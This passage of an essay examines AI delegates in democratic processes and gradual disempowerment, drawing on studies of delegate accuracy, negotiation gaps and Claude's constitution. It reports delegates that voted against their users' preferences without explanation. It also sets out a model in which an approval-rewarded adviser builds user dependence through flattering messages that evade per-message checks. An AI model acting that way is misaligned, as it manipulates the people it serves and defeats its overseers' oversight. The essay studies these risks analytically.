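4. It ranks all the proposed statements, and a voting rule picks a winner from everyone's rankings.
5. Once a week, she gets an email about the action most likely to have misrepresented her. She can edit or withdraw the opinion, and the site then works out the winner again.

Of the 91 people whose delegates had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, but there are signs that the delegates didn't represent them very well. On a measure of similarity with a maximum of 1, opinions that delegates wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when they interviewed the user about the topic beforehand. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33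 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that delegates filled gaps in their notes with views from the language model.

Correcting a delegate's notes also affects only future debates. A user who finds a mistake has to track down every old opinion it affected, and a more active delegate leaves more of them to find.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes an AI delegate that would vote without asking its owner only if her past choices made her position clear. Each owner could also decide how often the delegate had to check with her. This depends on the delegate detecting when her position is unclear.

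Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained language models on some of the choices that Brazilian volunteers made between pairs of policies from the two main presidential candidates' programmes in 2022. The models predicted the remaining choices better than a rule that people always side with the candidate closest to their politics. An AI delegate could therefore represent someone who likes one party's tax policy and another's schools policy, which a single vote for a candidate can't do.

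In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Fleming and Mayhew describe a smaller, less successful test, in which thirty students in a Stanford class trained AI delegates to vote on ten shareholder proposals. The delegates matched 62 per cent of their students' votes. That is better than a coin toss, but if a student approved seven of the ten proposals, a delegate that approved everything would have matched 70 per cent of her votes. Two delegates matched all ten votes. One of their students had asked her delegate to predict which questions she would find hardest, and the other had made his delegate argue with him.

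The class then put the delegates in a mock legislature where they could buy and sell votes. One switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most, and another voted against all of its student's preferences. Neither gave a clear reason. Several bribed delegates that already agreed with them. These delegates ran on a small, cheap model, and better ones would probably make fewer blunders. But many students discovered they didn't know what they thought about an issue, and some felt the AI was doing their thinking for them.

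An AI delegate that is usually right can still distort an election if its mistakes favor one side. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts too many Democratic votes for one group of voters. Running the model again and averaging the answers doesn't remove this kind of error.

Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, reports a study in which 746 people tried AI delegates that debated AI policy. Most preferred taking part directly, but participants liked delegates better than giving their views to a single AI model. Delegates closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly. They therefore look most useful for the many consultations that people would otherwise miss.

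### Who gets the better delegate

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals without consulting anyone, including one in which a man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to his own. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which it randomly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, and the weaker one sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. On average, the stronger model sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

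The people with weaker delegates didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds a similar gap between stronger and weaker models in simulated supply chains. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when it was the seller.

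Skill in giving instructions may matter too. Telling agents to bargain hard made no clear difference in Anthropic's market, but in Prabhu's experiments, delegates had more influence if their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative. In a public debate between delegates, people could therefore gain influence by making theirs stubborn.

A government could narrow these gaps by giving everyone the same good delegate. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that companies and states would still have better ones, because they can pay for stronger models and let them think for longer. Today a citizen can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human thinking. A company's AI agents can also share information and follow one strategy, while personal delegates have many different aims. Kulveit thinks that delegates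 would help a little but that people also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

Kulveit may underrate how much AI delegates could help people organise. A few large companies have always been able to lobby together more easily than thousands of scattered workers. The former buyers want the same law as many others who have lost similar jobs, and their delegates could find those people in an afternoon.

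However, legislators may stop listening if everyone's delegate writes to them. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes a go-kart track in Sydney that was about to lose its lease. Its supporters used AI to help them send the council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record for a planning application was 800. The track's operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them. A council that receives this many submissions every week will have AI read them, and then it may be that neither the sender nor anyone at the council has read a particular letter.

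A delegate's provider can also distort its advice. In Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Hall discusses voting advice in Japan that depended on which news sites the AI could read. Providers may also have a stake in the result. If a former buyer asks her delegate whether to support a tax on AI, its provider might have to pay that tax. She would be safer if she could take her delegate's notes to another provider and compare the answers. However, a second provider may not give her a very different answer. Habermolt already accepts delegates that users run elsewhere, and their opinions were as alike as those of the site's own delegates.

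### AI that refuses to help seize power

An AI delegate serves its user, but people may also need AI that sometimes disobeys. AI systems that replace soldiers and police would have to refuse some orders, as the tsar's troops did in 1917.

Anthropic tries to train its Claude models to represent people and protect their institutions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage on this from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Claude should not help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to shoot peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break competition law.

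The same constitution generally puts human oversight of AI ahead of Claude's other aims for now, because training may have given Claude flawed values. Claude may decline a task, but it shouldn't deceive its overseers or resist correction. This is a sensible precaution in case a model wrongly believes it is preventing a coup, but it also means whoever controls Claude's training could remove the refusals.

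Critics have therefore concentrated on Anthropic's own power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* judges AI companies' constitutions by the old principle that power must be divided to deter abuse. An article in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's doesn't set out to do. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, asks for outside supervision. All these changes would make the refusals harder to remove.

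The constitution judges whether power is legitimate by how somebody got it, whether they remain accountable and whether they act openly. These tests wouldn't have helped the appliance maker's staff, because the firm passed all three. It bought its systems legally, its directors answered to shareholders, and it hid nothing. The AI was asked to find cheaper steel, which a conscientious human buyer would also have done, and nobody asked it to remove people from the running of the firm. Displacement may never involve an order that the recipient can recognize as wrong, as a soldier can when told to fire on a crowd.

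Anthropic could write a broader rule requiring Claude to refuse any work that might cost people influence. Claude would then have to turn down much ordinary office work, and customers would switch to a rival's model. The rule would also give one company a lot of power, because Anthropic would be deciding which jobs the rest of society had to keep.

The constitution comes closer to addressing displacement where it deals with people's independent judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason well for themselves, and to avoid encouraging reliance that they wouldn't endorse if they thought about it. But the appliance maker's directors did think about it, and endorsed relying on a system that was right more often than they were. An AI could still warn the board, without refusing anything, that nobody at the firm could check the AI's plans any longer. That warning would be valuable, though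 the directors might not heed it while their rival was cutting prices.

### Changing institutions along with AI

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that AI can't serve people well if the institutions around it are pursuing something else. For example, someone joins a social network because she wants closer friendships, but the company measures daily users and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Neither figure shows whether her friendships became closer. Edelman and colleagues want to align AI and institutions together, so that what people care about isn't lost as it passes from them to the institutions.

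Edelman and colleagues blame part of the problem on how computers represent values. A list of preferences records that a user chose to keep scrolling, but not whether she was enjoying herself or couldn't stop. A written instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't define help, so the AI has to guess. They propose "thick models of value", which would record what someone cares about, why, and how it fits with her other values. An assistant using one might ask a user who wants to be healthy whether she means having more energy or living longer.

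Researchers have built and tested one method of this kind, called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot asks people about a hard case, such as what ChatGPT should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and then asks what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might end up caring whether the girl could talk to an older person she trusts. Participants then judge which of two values would be wiser to follow in that situation, and an algorithm combines their judgements. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, although people have much less at stake in a study about a chatbot than in a vote on their taxes.

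Most of the other ideas are still proposals, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". The proposal most relevant to displacement is for market intermediaries, AI agents that would make contracts for thousands of customers at once. An intermediary might negotiate a contract that a single customer never could, such as one that pays an AI companion company according to how much its users' lives have improved by their own standards, instead of a monthly fee for each user.

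An intermediary could also help with the appliance maker's problem. Suppose it buys one appliance a year for each of two million households and deals only with manufacturers that keep ten human buyers on staff. Ten buyers cost about $1 million a year, so if one manufacturer supplied all the households, each would pay about 50 cents more per appliance. The rival could still dismiss its buyers, but it would lose two million sales a year. Chassang's simulated farms used boycotts similarly, but here people would decide what to enforce.

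This works only while companies need household customers, so an automated mine that sells to automated factories could ignore the intermediary. It is also hard to measure whether someone's life has improved. A company paid by results might find it cheaper to influence how its users answer the questions than to help them. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the problems they haven't solved.

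Edelman and colleagues also propose AI representatives that could bargain for the public as fast as a company's AI makes plans. For example, if a company's AI sought permits for a project that would displace thousands of residents, the residents' representative could negotiate limits before the permits were granted. Nobody has shown that this would work, and Edelman and colleagues warn that representatives lack accountability if they only extrapolate from people's past preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that law will have to protect human participation in important decisions, because competition will otherwise push people out.

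### When an adviser shapes the wishes it represents

An AI delegate is supposed to do what its user wants, but years of its advice may have shaped what she wants. She might give it a perfect score for representing her because it had persuaded her to agree with it.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models one part of this problem, how much of the advice a person comes to follow. It leaves out changes in what she wants. In Oberman's example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the way alone, although she still wants to go to the same places.

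Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. It changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\delta$ is how quickly her reliance fades and $\eta$ is how much the latest message adds to it. A plain, helpful answer has an $\eta$ of zero. A flattering message that makes her feel she needs the adviser has a higher one.

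The adviser's reward is her approval. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so she approves of it less now. But people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate it more highly, so the message raises her approval a little in every later round.

In Oberman's numerical example, such a message lowers approval by 0.1 units and raises reliance from zero to 1 per cent, which adds 0.01 units of approval in each later round. The adviser values each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The extra approval is worth about 0.097 over 14 later rounds, less than the 0.1 lost, and about 0.102 over 15. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to answer plainly in a 15-round conversation but to start building reliance in a 16-round one.

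If the conversation never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser sends about 64 of these messages in a row, until the person follows its advice 47 per cent of the time. It stops there because the gain from further reliance no longer justifies another message. An adviser that weights each round at 99 per cent of the one before continues until she follows its advice about 90 per cent of the time. In this example, the adviser steers her towards an easy task and away from the harder one she values, so every increase in reliance leaves her worse off.

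A safety check before release wouldn't prevent this, because her reliance on the adviser is still low at that point. Checking each message wouldn't either, since no single message has much effect. Asking her whether she is happy with the adviser could make matters worse, because the adviser is working to increase her approval. Some Claude users gave high ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

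The model gives qualified support to two safeguards. The first is a cap on the adviser's influence that nothing in the conversation can raise. The cap limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but the adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to that level. The cap may also have to be very low. With the 95 per cent figure, Oberman's general guarantee has value only if she follows the advice less than 5 per cent of the time, and few people would pay for a delegate whose advice they followed so rarely.

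The other safeguard is to wipe the adviser's memory often enough that it never benefits from building reliance. In the example, that means at least every 15 rounds. But a delegate needs its memory to represent anyone, and Habermolt's delegates carry their notes from one debate to the next. Wiping the memory also doesn't change the user's habits, so she may begin the next conversation with as much trust as she had at the end of the last. Switching providers regularly could partly achieve the same effect without destroying her notes, because a company that expects to lose her soon has less to gain from making her dependent.

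Neither safeguard reverses what the adviser has already persuaded her to do. Oberman also points out that officials who set a limit on influence may rely on AI advice, so the limit might not stay independent of that advice. People also lose skills they don't use, even if the adviser never tries to make them dependent. If a delegate has spent ten years comparing steel suppliers for one of the former buyers, wiping its memory won't enable her to compare them herself.
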